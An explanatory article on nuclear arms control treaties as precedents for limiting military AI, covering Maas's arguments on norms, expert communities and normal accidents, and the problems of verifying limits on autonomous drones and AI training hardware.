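# Nuclear arms control as a precedent for limiting military AI

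## Which nuclear agreements are used as precedents for limiting military AI?

Nuclear arms control is the set of agreements through which states have restricted the testing, spread, number and deployment of nuclear weapons. Its main treaties run from a 1963 test ban to New START, a 2010 US-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026. As armed forces have adopted artificial intelligence (AI), scholars have studied these agreements to ask whether rival states could also agree to limit its military use. The best-known study is a 2019 article by Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance. The comparison is appealing because the United States and the Soviet Union signed limits even though they were enemies and each thought its nuclear weapons vital.

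### Military AI and the reasons for limiting it

Military AI means AI that armed forces develop or use, including autonomous weapons, targeting software and command-support models. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human approval. For example, a drone may circle over an area, recognise a type of vehicle through its camera and dive on it. Targeting software searches satellite images or drone video and marks likely targets for an officer, who decides whether to strike. Command-support models are less directly involved in attacks. Staff officers use them to summarise intelligence or to draft possible responses to an enemy move, and a commander picks one.

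Arms control is agreement between states to limit the development, testing, number, deployment or use of weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a historical study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), includes non-binding texts and even unspoken mutual restraint in this definition, and finds that arms control of any kind is the exception among competing states. It also considers a ban on all military AI unrealistic, because much of the technology will go into work such as predicting when an engine needs repair. A promise of "no AI" would resemble a promise not to industrialise in the late nineteenth century, so the realistic candidates for arms control are particular uses of AI.

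Reasons to limit military AI include the risks of accidents, of an arms race in which each side fields systems early because it expects the other to, and of unintended escalation, where a conflict grows beyond what either government wanted. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), an editorial by the group's director, Daryl Kimball, connects these risks. Faster systems leave commanders less time to think. Under that pressure, they may receive a menu of options generated by software, and people under stress tend to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgement (automation bias), even though AI systems often sound confident when they are wrong. Kimball also fears that autonomous weapons could strike sites connected with nuclear forces and provoke a nuclear response. He argues for restraint and describes how harm could occur, but doesn't estimate how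 likely it is.

The humanitarian case for limiting military AI does not depend on the risk of escalation. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wants prohibitions on autonomous weapons that target people and on systems that humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control.

Most AI competition differs from an arms race, in which rival states build up weapons because the other side is doing so. Companies build models to sell to customers, the same model can write software and translate contracts, and a country can gain from progress made abroad by buying the product. CNAS compares AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, and nobody would call the spread of electricity an arms race, although armies used it. The phrase "AI arms race" can also do damage, because a government that believes it is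 in a race has a reason to skip safety testing.

The phrase fits military systems much better. The Arms Control Association describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to put AI into conventional forces and nuclear command systems, in search of what the Pentagon calls a "decision advantage", which exists only relative to an opponent. But the race may be slower than the talk about it suggests. CNAS suspects that much of the hype exceeds what militaries invest, and Perry World House (2026), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that what matters is how fast armed forces can absorb AI into training and doctrine, which is much slower than the pace of new model releases.

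### The treaties

The nuclear agreements restrain two kinds of proliferation. Horizontal proliferation is the spread of a weapon to more states, and vertical proliferation is the growth or improvement of arsenals in states that already have it. A treaty can limit one effectively while doing almost nothing about the other.

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August 1963. It prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground, so the signatories continued to develop new warheads. The treaty is still in force, although France and China never joined.

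The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968, took effect in 1970 and remains in force. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and Article VI commits the recognised nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. The treaty has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel stayed outside it and built weapons, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

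In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements, one limiting missile launchers and the other limiting missile defences. The interim agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles on land and in submarines for five years. It did not count warheads, so both countries kept fitting more of them to each missile. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each side two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, reduced to one in 1974. The reasoning was that if one country could shield itself, its rival would build more missiles. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

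The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated a class of weapons. It required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whatever warhead they carried. By 1991 they had destroyed nearly 2,700. The United States left the treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden missile.

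**Reductions.** The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, cut each side to 6,000 warheads under the treaty's counting rules and 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers. It took effect in 1994 and expired in 2009. New START, signed in 2010, set lower limits. *The Aftermath*, an analysis by the Federation of American Scientists, lists them for each country: 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed launchers, and 800 launchers in all, deployed or not. The limit of 800 was meant to stop either side from keeping a large reserve of launchers that would let it expand quickly.

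These treaties are precedents for different things, and citing "nuclear arms control" in general can obscure the difference. A ban on small armed drones would resemble the INF Treaty, since it would remove a whole class of weapon. Restricting the sale of advanced chips so that fewer states can build powerful military systems would be more like the NPT. A promise to keep AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons has no close counterpart among these treaties, because it would restrict how a government runs its own chain of command, whereas the treaties restrict explosions, objects and the transfer of weapons.

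### The state of the regime

New START weakened for years before it ended. The two governments extended it in 2021, days before it was due to lapse. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation and stopped exchanging data, and the United States responded in kind. Both countries nonetheless more or less kept to the treaty's limits. According to FAS, the US State Department found no large-scale Russian activity above them, though it thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024. Russia then offered to keep to the central limits for a year after expiry, without verification, but the treaty lapsed on 5 February 2026 with no such arrangement in place. That day President Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead of an extension, in a post quoted in the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026).

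FAS calls this the first time since 1972 without a treaty cap on strategic nuclear weapons. That slightly overstates how continuous the treaty limits were. SALT I lapsed in 1977, the US Senate never ratified its successor, and START took effect only in 1994, so for much of the time between 1977 and 1994 any ceiling rested on stated policy. This matters for military AI, where a binding treaty may be the hardest kind of agreement to get. The history is consistent with the CNAS study's finding that an agreement's legal status has had little bearing on whether states kept to it.

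No successor is under negotiation. The American, Chinese and Russian presidents put nuclear weapons on the agenda when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, but *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reported no arms-control commitments, only a dialogue on nuclear risks with no time frame. China has long resisted formal talks, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller than the other two. *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Arms Control Association, 2026) notes that the three countries, with Britain and France, have had a formal nuclear dialogue since 2010, without tangible results on disarmament.

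The NPT remains legally binding, but its parties have struggled to agree at the review conferences they hold every five years or so. The 2026 conference ended in May, after four weeks, without a consensus document. Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026) reports that the parties last agreed on a text in 2010. The 2026 negotiators also dropped language directly relevant to AI. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) notes that the first draft mentioned maintaining human control over nuclear weapons, but the fourth revision removed the reference. The document then failed for other reasons, chiefly a dispute over Iran.

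Talks on military AI have fared no better. In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that bans blinding lasers among other things, met in Geneva to consider negotiating rules on autonomous weapons. Edwards reported that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and about a dozen against, but the opponents include the United States, Russia and Israel. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that the conference did not agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one.

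The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) relayed a report, based on unnamed sources, that officials preparing the Shenzhen summit were discussing a narrower measure, limits on AI in nuclear command. Officials announced no such limits at the summit, but the subject had come up as an area of possible consensus once larger disputes were no longer on the agenda.

The decay of the nuclear treaties does not by itself disqualify them as precedents. CNAS counts an agreement as successful if it restrained states, even for a limited period, and by that measure most of the treaties above succeeded for a decade or more. But their collapse suggests that this restraint depended on circumstances that have since changed, and Perry World House doubts that a model built for two superpowers can be adapted to three nuclear peers.

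### The form of the argument

Stripped down, the case for using nuclear history runs like this:

1. Certain conditions made restraint on nuclear weapons possible.
2. Military AI shares some of those conditions.
3. So similar restraint on military AI may be possible.

The dates above do not establish what caused the restraint. CNAS groups the likely causes into desirability and feasibility. Desirability is how much states want a limit, which depends on a weapon's military value weighed against its perceived horror or the instability it brings. Feasibility depends on whether the parties can draw a clear line, comply with it and check on each other, and on how many states have to agree. On this account, the US-Soviet treaties could survive complicated rules because only two parties had to agree and the rules governed peacetime arsenals, not conduct in battle. A sceptic could argue instead that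 the superpowers gave up what they could spare. CNAS itself holds that the military value of nuclear weapons has prevented full disarmament. If the sceptic is right, the precedent applies only to uses of AI that no major military much wants.

Whether military AI shares the relevant conditions is a separate dispute about present technology, and the answer depends on the application. A rule on AI in nuclear command needs few signatures because only nine states have nuclear weapons, while a rule on cheap autonomous drones would need many because far more states can acquire them. Critics who say that AI is too widespread and too hard to define for the nuclear comparison to work are disputing that it shares these conditions. Their objection is stronger against limits on drones than against limits on AI in nuclear command.

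Someone could accept both premises and still doubt the conclusion, because sharing some conditions is not enough if the missing one was indispensable. The conclusion is only that restraint may be possible, which a single precedent can support without making restraint likely. If the analogy failed, that would not prove that military AI is beyond control, because there are other precedents. CNAS thinks the closest parallel is the period around 1900, when states tried to regulate submarines, aircraft and poison gas as industry produced them, with very mixed results.

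## What lessons did Matthijs Maas draw from nuclear history?

In *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (2019), Maas argues that norms written into institutions can slow the spread of a weapon and that organised experts can bring about arms control. Both lessons are encouraging for anyone who wants to limit military AI. But he also argues that many military AI systems will remain prone to accidents that human control, the safeguard governments promise most often, can't reliably prevent.

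Maas had made these arguments in two separate papers in 2018. In a short paper, he used the argument about norms and experts to challenge the common beliefs that AI arms races were inevitable and that governments would ignore any call for restraint that went against their interests. *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (2018) made the accident argument about AI in general, with military use as the worst case.

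### Norms and the spread of weapons

A norm is a shared expectation about how a respectable state behaves. The main nuclear example is the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons, which the NPT wrote into law. The treaty works partly by making a bomb slower and more expensive to build. Members must let international inspectors account for their nuclear material, and exporters withhold sensitive equipment from countries that refuse. These measures would not stop a rich industrial country such as Japan if it decided to build a bomb.

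The NPT can also change what states want. A government thinking about a bomb often fears that a neighbour will get one first, and the neighbour's promise not to build one, backed by inspections, removes some of that fear. After ratification, officials who want a bomb have to argue for breaking a treaty, and they face opposition from the diplomats who negotiated it and the power companies that import reactor fuel. The treaty can change which choice brings prestige, too. The political scientist Scott Sagan's *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996) contrasts France around 1960, whose leaders saw the bomb as the mark of a great power, with Ukraine in the early 1990s, whose leaders could gain standing by giving up the Soviet warheads on their soil and joining the NPT.

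President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and only nine have them now. Supporters of the treaty cite that gap, but Kennedy's guess may have been too high.

A rival explanation is that the superpowers deserve most of the credit. On this view, countries went without the bomb because the United States protected them or threatened to stop. Taiwan ratified the NPT in 1970 but still worked towards a weapon until Washington forced it to shut the programme down in 1988. South Korea ratified in 1975 while running a secret programme, which ended more because of American threats to the alliance than because of the treaty. Even Ukraine partly fits, since it received money and security assurances, and Moscow had kept the launch codes. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from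 nuclear history, relays a related argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading further.

Sweden is harder to explain this way. It was neutral, had no formal guarantee and had done serious research towards a bomb, yet it gave up the option and signed the NPT in 1968. Swedish planners did expect some American help in a war, however, so Sweden isn't a clear counterexample. Statistical evidence also suggests that the treaty helped. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu found that states which ratified the NPT were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, after allowing for the possibility that the states most willing to join may have been the least interested in a bomb.

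In the hardest cases, security guarantees and pressure were probably the main reasons states did not acquire nuclear weapons, and the treaty made it easier to restrain them. A superpower meets less resistance when it presses an ally to follow a rule that nearly every state has accepted than when it states only its own preference. This is a weaker claim than that norms restrained states by themselves, but it is compatible with Maas's claim that norms can "counter or slow" proliferation.

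Half of that mechanism is missing for military AI. The United States can promise to defend an ally with its nuclear weapons, so that the ally needs none of its own. A similar promise seems unlikely to persuade a country to do without autonomous drones, because armies would use them in ordinary fighting and not just hold them in reserve.

Concern for reputation could still restrain states to some extent. AMC Insights (2026) recommends limiting autonomous weapons in the same way as cluster munitions, which were the subject of a treaty that willing states negotiated at a series of conferences, known as the Oslo process, without waiting for the major military powers. Because of that treaty, which has 111 members, using cluster munitions now damages a state's reputation. But a norm of this kind seems to hold best among the states least tempted to break it. The United States, Russia and China never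 joined the treaty, and Lithuania left it in 2025 because it feared a Russian attack.

A norm can matter even when states break it. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* gives the example of biological weapons. The Soviet Union violated the convention against them on a large scale, yet almost no state will admit to having any, and scientists could not admit to working on them. Secrecy is a handicap for a weapon that needs laboratories, tests and trained troops, but it would be less of one for a forbidden mode in a drone's software.

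### Experts and the ABM Treaty

An epistemic community is a network of experts who share knowledge, standards of proof and policy aims, and whose advice shapes what governments want. The standard nuclear example comes from Emanuel Adler's *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992), which traces the ABM Treaty to a small group of American strategists.

The group formed in the late 1950s among economists, physicists and military analysts at places such as the RAND Corporation, Harvard and MIT. Its members wanted to make nuclear war less likely in a world that still had nuclear weapons, whereas most earlier proposals had aimed at disarmament. According to Péczeli (2024), the central claim of Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) is that arms control and deterrence are compatible because both serve the same national security objectives.

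The theory led to the strange conclusion that two nuclear rivals are safer if both stay vulnerable to each other's missiles. If each country can retaliate after any attack, neither gains by striking first. Missile defence in one country weakens the other's ability to retaliate, so the other builds more missiles, and in a crisis it may be afraid to wait before striking. No two nuclear-armed countries had fought a nuclear war, so the strategists had only their reasoning and their standing as experts to support this.

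They next had to win over officials. This became easier when several of them took jobs in the Kennedy administration, which also set up an Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961, giving the idea a permanent office in Washington. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, came to oppose a large missile shield, but under pressure from Congress and the military he announced a small one in 1967, officially directed against China.

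The Soviets took longer to persuade. American and Soviet scientists met at the Pugwash conferences, a series of private meetings on nuclear dangers. At the 1964 conference in Udaipur, India, the Americans Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper against missile defence but did not convince their Soviet colleagues. McNamara made the case to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey, in 1967, but Kosygin thought it perverse to object to weapons that protected people. The contacts continued, more Soviet scientists and officials came to see defences as part of the arms race, and the two governments signed the ABM Treaty in 1972.

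Soviet leaders had other reasons to sign. Their defences around Moscow worked poorly, and after an American system survived in the Senate by a single vote in 1969, they faced a contest in expensive technology against a richer rival. Adler's account is most convincing on the form of the agreement, since two enemies would hardly have thought of promising to stay defenceless unless somebody had first worked out why they should. It is less convincing as proof that the Soviet Union would otherwise have refused any limit.

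AI researchers have mostly tried public appeals. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, describe a July 2015 open letter in which AI experts and roboticists called for a ban on autonomous weapons and compared the weapons' revolutionary potential to that of gunpowder and nuclear weapons. Such a letter can show that experts agree, but it doesn't put them in office, as happened in 1961, or arrange for them to meet their foreign counterparts.

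A closer parallel is the dialogue on AI and national security that Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have convened since 2019. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) summarises proposals that two participants, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, published in September 2026. Sisson wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. The country under attack might have only minutes to decide whether the attack was ordered or caused by a malfunction.

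Jiang proposed explicit bans on AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems, along with protection for energy, finance and healthcare. He also asked for a shared definition of meaningful human control, the proposed requirement that people keep real judgement and authority over the use of force. Without one, the two governments could use the same term for very different amounts of automation. Finally, he proposed a military hotline for AI incidents. If one country's defensive software responded automatically to suspicious activity and the other country mistook the response for an attack, a call could establish that nobody had ordered it.

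The governments have adopted something like the hotline and little else. At a summit in Washington later that month, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which differ mainly in that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that the talks were still to come, and that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. It is unclear whether the experts influenced any of this. American officials proposed the notification channel within days of the experts' publication, which suggests the idea was already circulating.

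In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) classes the September agreement as a confidence-building measure, a step that reduces misunderstanding without limiting weapons. She argues that it is not arms control, because it restrains neither country's AI and has no verification or enforcement. The Cold War had many confidence-building measures, beginning with the Moscow-Washington hotline. The two governments set it up in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis and two months before they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty.

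A hotline is useful only if the other side answers. AsiaOne cites Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who notes that Chinese officials refused American calls during the "spy balloon" incident of February 2023. In her view, no one in the Chinese system wants to speak to the Americans until the top leadership decides on a response, which can take days. An automated exchange of cyberattacks would end before the leadership reached that decision.

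The strategists in Adler's history had to bring an American idea to Moscow in 1960, whereas Sisson and Jiang have the advantage of coming from a forum that has included the United States and China from the start. Their disadvantage is that Washington has no agency that does for AI what the one created in 1961 did for nuclear arms control. AsiaOne reports that China has made AI a formal responsibility of its foreign ministry's arms control department, while the United States divides the subject among the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other bodies.

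Maas returned to the subject in a 2025 book. His self-interview about it, *Infrequently asked questions about my new book 'Architectures of Global AI Governance'*, includes a question about the prospects for expert-led arms control on military AI. Rayón-Viña (2026), in *A Review of Matthijs M. Maas' Book, Architectures of Global AI Governance*, objects that the book does not explain in detail who would fund and oversee the experts who bring theoretical ideas to regulators. In the 1960s, much of the funding for such experts came from the US government and large foundations.

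### Normal accidents and human control

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the idea of a normal accident after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A normal accident may be rare, but it follows from the design of the system, even if nobody has been unusually careless.

Perrow argued that accidents become hard to avoid when a system is both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts interact in ways the operators can't see or foresee, so when something goes wrong they can't tell which part has failed. A tightly coupled system has, in Perrow's words, "no slack or buffer or give between two items", so trouble in one part reaches the next before anyone can step in. If a system is only complex, its operators have time to work out the problem. If it is only tightly coupled, like an assembly line, engineers can predict how a fault will spread and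 install a cut-off.

On the night of 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The satellites scanned the edge of the earth for the heat of rocket engines. The sun, the satellite and high clouds had lined up so that reflected sunlight resembled a launch, which the designers had not foreseen. The coupling was tight because a missile takes only about half an hour to fly between the two countries, and Soviet leaders would have had to decide whether to retaliate well before it landed. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm.

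Petrov's story shows that a person can stop a normal accident, but he had unusual advantages. He was an engineer who knew that the system was new and did not fully trust it. He expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles. Ground radar, which worked independently of the satellites, showed no missiles.

Operators without such advantages have done worse. During the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot air-defence batteries misidentified friendly aircraft and shot them down. Maas cites these cases as examples of automation bias, because the crews were nominally in control but trusted the system and approved its mistaken requests out of habit.

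An AI targeting system can easily meet both of Perrow's conditions. Suppose one ranks buildings for attack by combining drone video with a database of military sites. The database still lists a clinic as a barracks because an army unit used the building two years ago. Engineers trained the video model partly on labels from that database, so it also scores the building as military. An analyst sees two sources agree, although both rest on the same old entry. How tight the coupling is depends on the army. If an officer has a day to decide and can send a drone back for another look, there is slack. But nobody can recall a bomb, and if the software passes fifty targets an hour to crews already in the air, the officer has about a minute to decide on each.

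The officer in the fast version has formal control but little chance of catching the error. Maas therefore considers assurances of meaningful human control "largely inadequate". In his 2018 paper on accidents, he adds that an operator in this position may serve mainly as someone to blame afterwards. He warns against adding more automatic safeguards, since each one can itself fail or interact unexpectedly with the rest of the system. People may also learn less from near-misses than they did in the nuclear case. Petrov's alarm was impossible to overlook, but if a system misclassifies a clinic and nobody bombs it, the error may leave no trace.

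Maas accepts that a human check can work. When a court uses software to help with sentencing, the decision isn't urgent and the output passes through a slow human institution before it takes effect, so people have time to notice errors. In healthcare or transport, everyone involved also wants the system to be safe and has a reason to share lessons. Neither protection exists in battle, where speed brings an advantage and the enemy is trying to deceive the system.

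One weakness of the theory is that it does not predict how often normal accidents will happen. Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) found more dangerous failures in the American nuclear forces than an optimist would have expected, but none of them led to a nuclear explosion. Defenders of human control can fairly argue that a safeguard that sometimes fails may still be worth having. This argument is easier to accept for rare nuclear alarms than for software that handles thousands of targets, where even a small error rate means regular deaths.

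Another reply is that governments can put human control into practice. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted by Lonergan. Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements must now turn this principle into operational safeguards. Judging from the cases above, these would probably have to include a minimum time for the decision, a second source of information that does not share the first one's errors, and an operator who can refuse without being punished. Maas similarly suggests making systems less tightly coupled and less opaque, and limiting their speed or autonomy outside the conditions for which they were designed.

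The 2024 statement is still far from this. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, which humans already made in 1983. The danger then came from the warning system, which the statement does not mention. The two leaders may also have given up very little by agreeing to it. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* observes that authoritarian rulers are especially unwilling to hand over consequential decisions, and that in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who is also the party leader, can order a nuclear launch. The proposals of September 2026 would go further, since Jiang's shared definition would require both armed forces to specify what their operators actually do.

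### The differences that Maas concedes

Maas accepts that there are "key differences" between AI and nuclear weapons. Hatz cites the 2019 article for two of them: AI is a general-purpose technology used across the whole economy, and compliance with limits on AI is hard to verify. The first difference is also Maas's reason for not calling AI competition as a whole an arms race.

These concessions weaken the lesson about norms most. The NPT could back its norm with inspections because a bomb requires material that few people have any other use for, and military AI has no obvious equivalent. The lesson about experts is less affected, since persuading an adversary does not depend on what the weapon is made of, though it is harder to win domestic support for an agreement that nobody can check. The argument about accidents hardly depends on the comparison. In the 2018 paper, Maas calls AI a profoundly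 different technology from nuclear weapons and bases the argument on how people operate the two. Perrow applied the same conditions to chemical plants and aircraft.

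## Could limits on military AI be verified as nuclear limits were?

Some limits on military AI could be verified this way. Inspectors can count armed drones, as they can count missiles. A limit on what a drone's software may decide is much harder to check, and the obvious ways of checking it would expose military secrets.

### How states checked nuclear limits

Verification means collecting and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests, and a dispute over verification helped decide what the first test ban would cover. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so American negotiators wanted the right to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three visits a year, but the United States asked for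 seven.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not findings from seismology. Visits also gave the visitors a chance to spy. Besides being four visits apart, the two sides disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language. The treaty they signed that August did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed visits to verify.

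Governments checked compliance with the Partial Test Ban Treaty through national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and other remote systems that can monitor another state without entering its territory. Radioactive particles from a test in the atmosphere drift across borders, where another country's instruments can detect them.

Underground tests became easier to check later. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union held the Joint Verification Experiments. Each let the other's scientists bring instruments to its test site and measure a nuclear explosion. Two years later they ratified a 1974 treaty that capped the size of underground tests.

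SALT I, the 1972 freeze on missile launchers, also depended on national technical means. Moscow had rejected inspections because it feared espionage, according to Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). Missile silos were easy to count by satellite because they are large and cannot move, and both governments promised not to hide them. But a satellite image of a closed silo doesn't show how many warheads are on the missile inside, so either country could add warheads without changing its launcher count.

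SALT II, which the two leaders signed in 1979 but the US Senate never ratified, dealt with this through a counting rule. Once a country had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every launcher for that type counted towards a lower cap, however many warheads its missile carried. The rule was practical because radar could track the test flights.

The INF Treaty of 1987 added inspectors. It banned the SS-20, a Soviet missile with three warheads, but permitted the SS-25, a long-range missile with one. Both travelled on trucks and came from the same factory at Votkinsk. The Americans worried that a banned SS-20 might be hidden inside a slightly larger SS-25 (The Moscow Times, 2012). American monitors therefore lived beside the factory and checked what left it by measuring its length and, when necessary, scanning it with X-rays.

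Inspectors at missile bases could use a neutron detector. Warheads emit neutrons, and a canister holding three warheads gives off a different pattern from one holding a single warhead. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, the Americans compared their readings with benchmarks from a special inspection in the summer of 1989. They could tell the missiles apart without opening the canister or learning how the warhead was built. Sandia Lab News reports that inspectors later used the same equipment under START and New START.

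Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, see the evidence available as the main difference between verifying nuclear limits and verifying AI limits. Trained experts on either side of a nuclear agreement can repeat a physical measurement and compare it with an objective standard. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks cannot yet produce evidence about a system's behaviour that all experts would accept.

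All these checks were between rivals. Such checks concern weapons that both sides admit to having, and each treaty needs its own procedure. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does a different job. Its inspectors work within a state to confirm that its civilian nuclear programme is civilian, mainly by tracking uranium and plutonium. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, with James McKeon, 2026) complains that AI researchers often treat the two kinds of check as interchangeable.

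Limits on military AI would mostly require rivals to check on each other, so some of the IAEA's methods are less useful as models. AMC Insights, a series from Uppsala University, reports that international agencies use remote monitoring, such as continuously running cameras, eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other do. It recommends continuous monitoring of computing for AI, with site visits as a backup. But rivals have seldom accepted such equipment from each other, so the figure is discouraging for military computing.

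### Why access is hard to grant

In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre return to the conditions for success they set out in the CNAS study, and argue that an agreement can last only if compliance can be checked. AI makes checking harder, because a weapon with advanced software can look the same as one without it.

Formal inspections are not always necessary. The treaties against landmines and cluster munitions require none, although members must be open about destroying their stocks. Violations can also be accidental. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany both held back from bombing cities, until German bombers hit central London by mistake in August 1940. Britain bombed Berlin in return and the restraint collapsed. A malfunctioning autonomous weapon could end an agreement in the same way.

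The access a country needs to detect cheating may also show it where its rival is weak. If the inspecting country learns too much, its rival is safer without the treaty. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman consider this problem an important reason why arms control is rare.

How much access inspectors need depends partly on distinguishability, which is how easily an outsider can tell a forbidden system from a permitted one. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missile silos with biotechnology. A silo has one obvious purpose and is visible to satellites, but a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, so an inspector has to enter a working factory and may see commercial secrets. Daley uses their comparison to help explain why the Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectorate, but adds that disputes over export controls and biodefence research also blocked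 one.

### An invented drone treaty

Suppose two rival countries agree that each may have 1,000 armed drones, of which 200 may attack without human approval. A person must approve every attack by the other 800. All the drones are the same model, with the same camera and processor.

A limit of 1,000 drones could work much like a limit on missiles. Each country would give the other a list of its drones, with serial numbers and locations, and inspectors would visit bases on short notice and check the list against what they found. Drones are easier to hide than missiles, so the count would be less certain, but the inspectors would at least know what to look for.

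Inspectors could not check the limit of 200 by looking at the drones, because the two kinds differ only in software. Suppose, generously, that the inspectors had a reliable test for which software a drone was running, and that one country had secretly switched 100 of its 800 human-controlled drones to autonomous attack. If the inspectors tested 20 of the 800 at random, they would have about a 93% chance of finding at least one altered drone. According to Baker, the IAEA accepts a similar probability, 90 to 95%, for detecting the diversion of the most sensitive nuclear material.

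But that calculation holds only if the altered drones are still altered when the inspectors arrive. A country can't rebuild a hundred missiles overnight, but it could load the permitted software before a visit and restore the forbidden version afterwards. The inspectors would then find no violation, even if they tested all 800. Lamberth and Scharre consider inspections a weak option for AI until someone solves this problem.

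A code inspection would have the same weakness and would reveal much more. To judge whether a drone could attack by itself, inspectors would want to know how it recognises a target, how certain it must be before attacking and what it does when it loses contact with its operator. An enemy who knew these things could disguise vehicles to fool the camera, or jam the radio link to make the drones turn back. The inspectors would also need proof that every other drone ran the code they had read.

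Lamberth and Scharre suggest several ways around the problem:

- **Fixed hardware.** The manufacturer could build the need for human approval into a chip that software can't change. A country could still replace the chip, but replacing hundreds would take longer than sending an update.
- **Continuous monitoring.** A device on each drone could alert the other country to any change in software. The danger is that a routine update on the eve of a conflict might look like cheating.
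- **Rules about behaviour.** Countries could agree, for example, how close an unmanned warship may come to other ships. Outsiders can see whether the ship obeys, but an update could change its behaviour the next day.
- **Limits on physical features.** The two countries could drop the distinction between 200 and 800 and agree on a lower limit for all armed drones of a certain size.

The last option has the best nuclear precedent, since the INF Treaty covered missiles with conventional warheads as well as nuclear ones. But it would require armies to give up drones that nobody objected to. SALT II's counting rule would be harder to copy, because a missile test is visible from abroad, whereas engineers can test a drone's targeting software in a simulator.

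The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, thinks it is a mistake to apply arms control's "count-and-cap verification logic" to AI at all. In this example, the objection holds for the limit of 200 but not for the limit of 1,000.

### Checking chips instead of software

Baker proposes checking the hardware that developers use to train large AI models. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, and each chip could keep a record of its activity that nobody could alter without leaving a trace. Inspectors would confirm that the chips were where their owners said and that the records were intact. Ideally, the records would show whether a training run had followed the rules without revealing the data or the model. One of Baker's example rules would require developers of large models for autonomous weapons to train them in ways that reduce unintended behaviour.

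The case for optimism is that nuclear negotiators overcame similar objections. Governments may not want to reveal where their computing centres are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Governments may also fear that inspectors will see too much, but under New START inspectors counted warheads under soft covers that hid their shape. Baker roughly calculates that the direct cost of AI inspections would be no more than about what states accept for IAEA checks, which had a budget of about $150 million in 2022.

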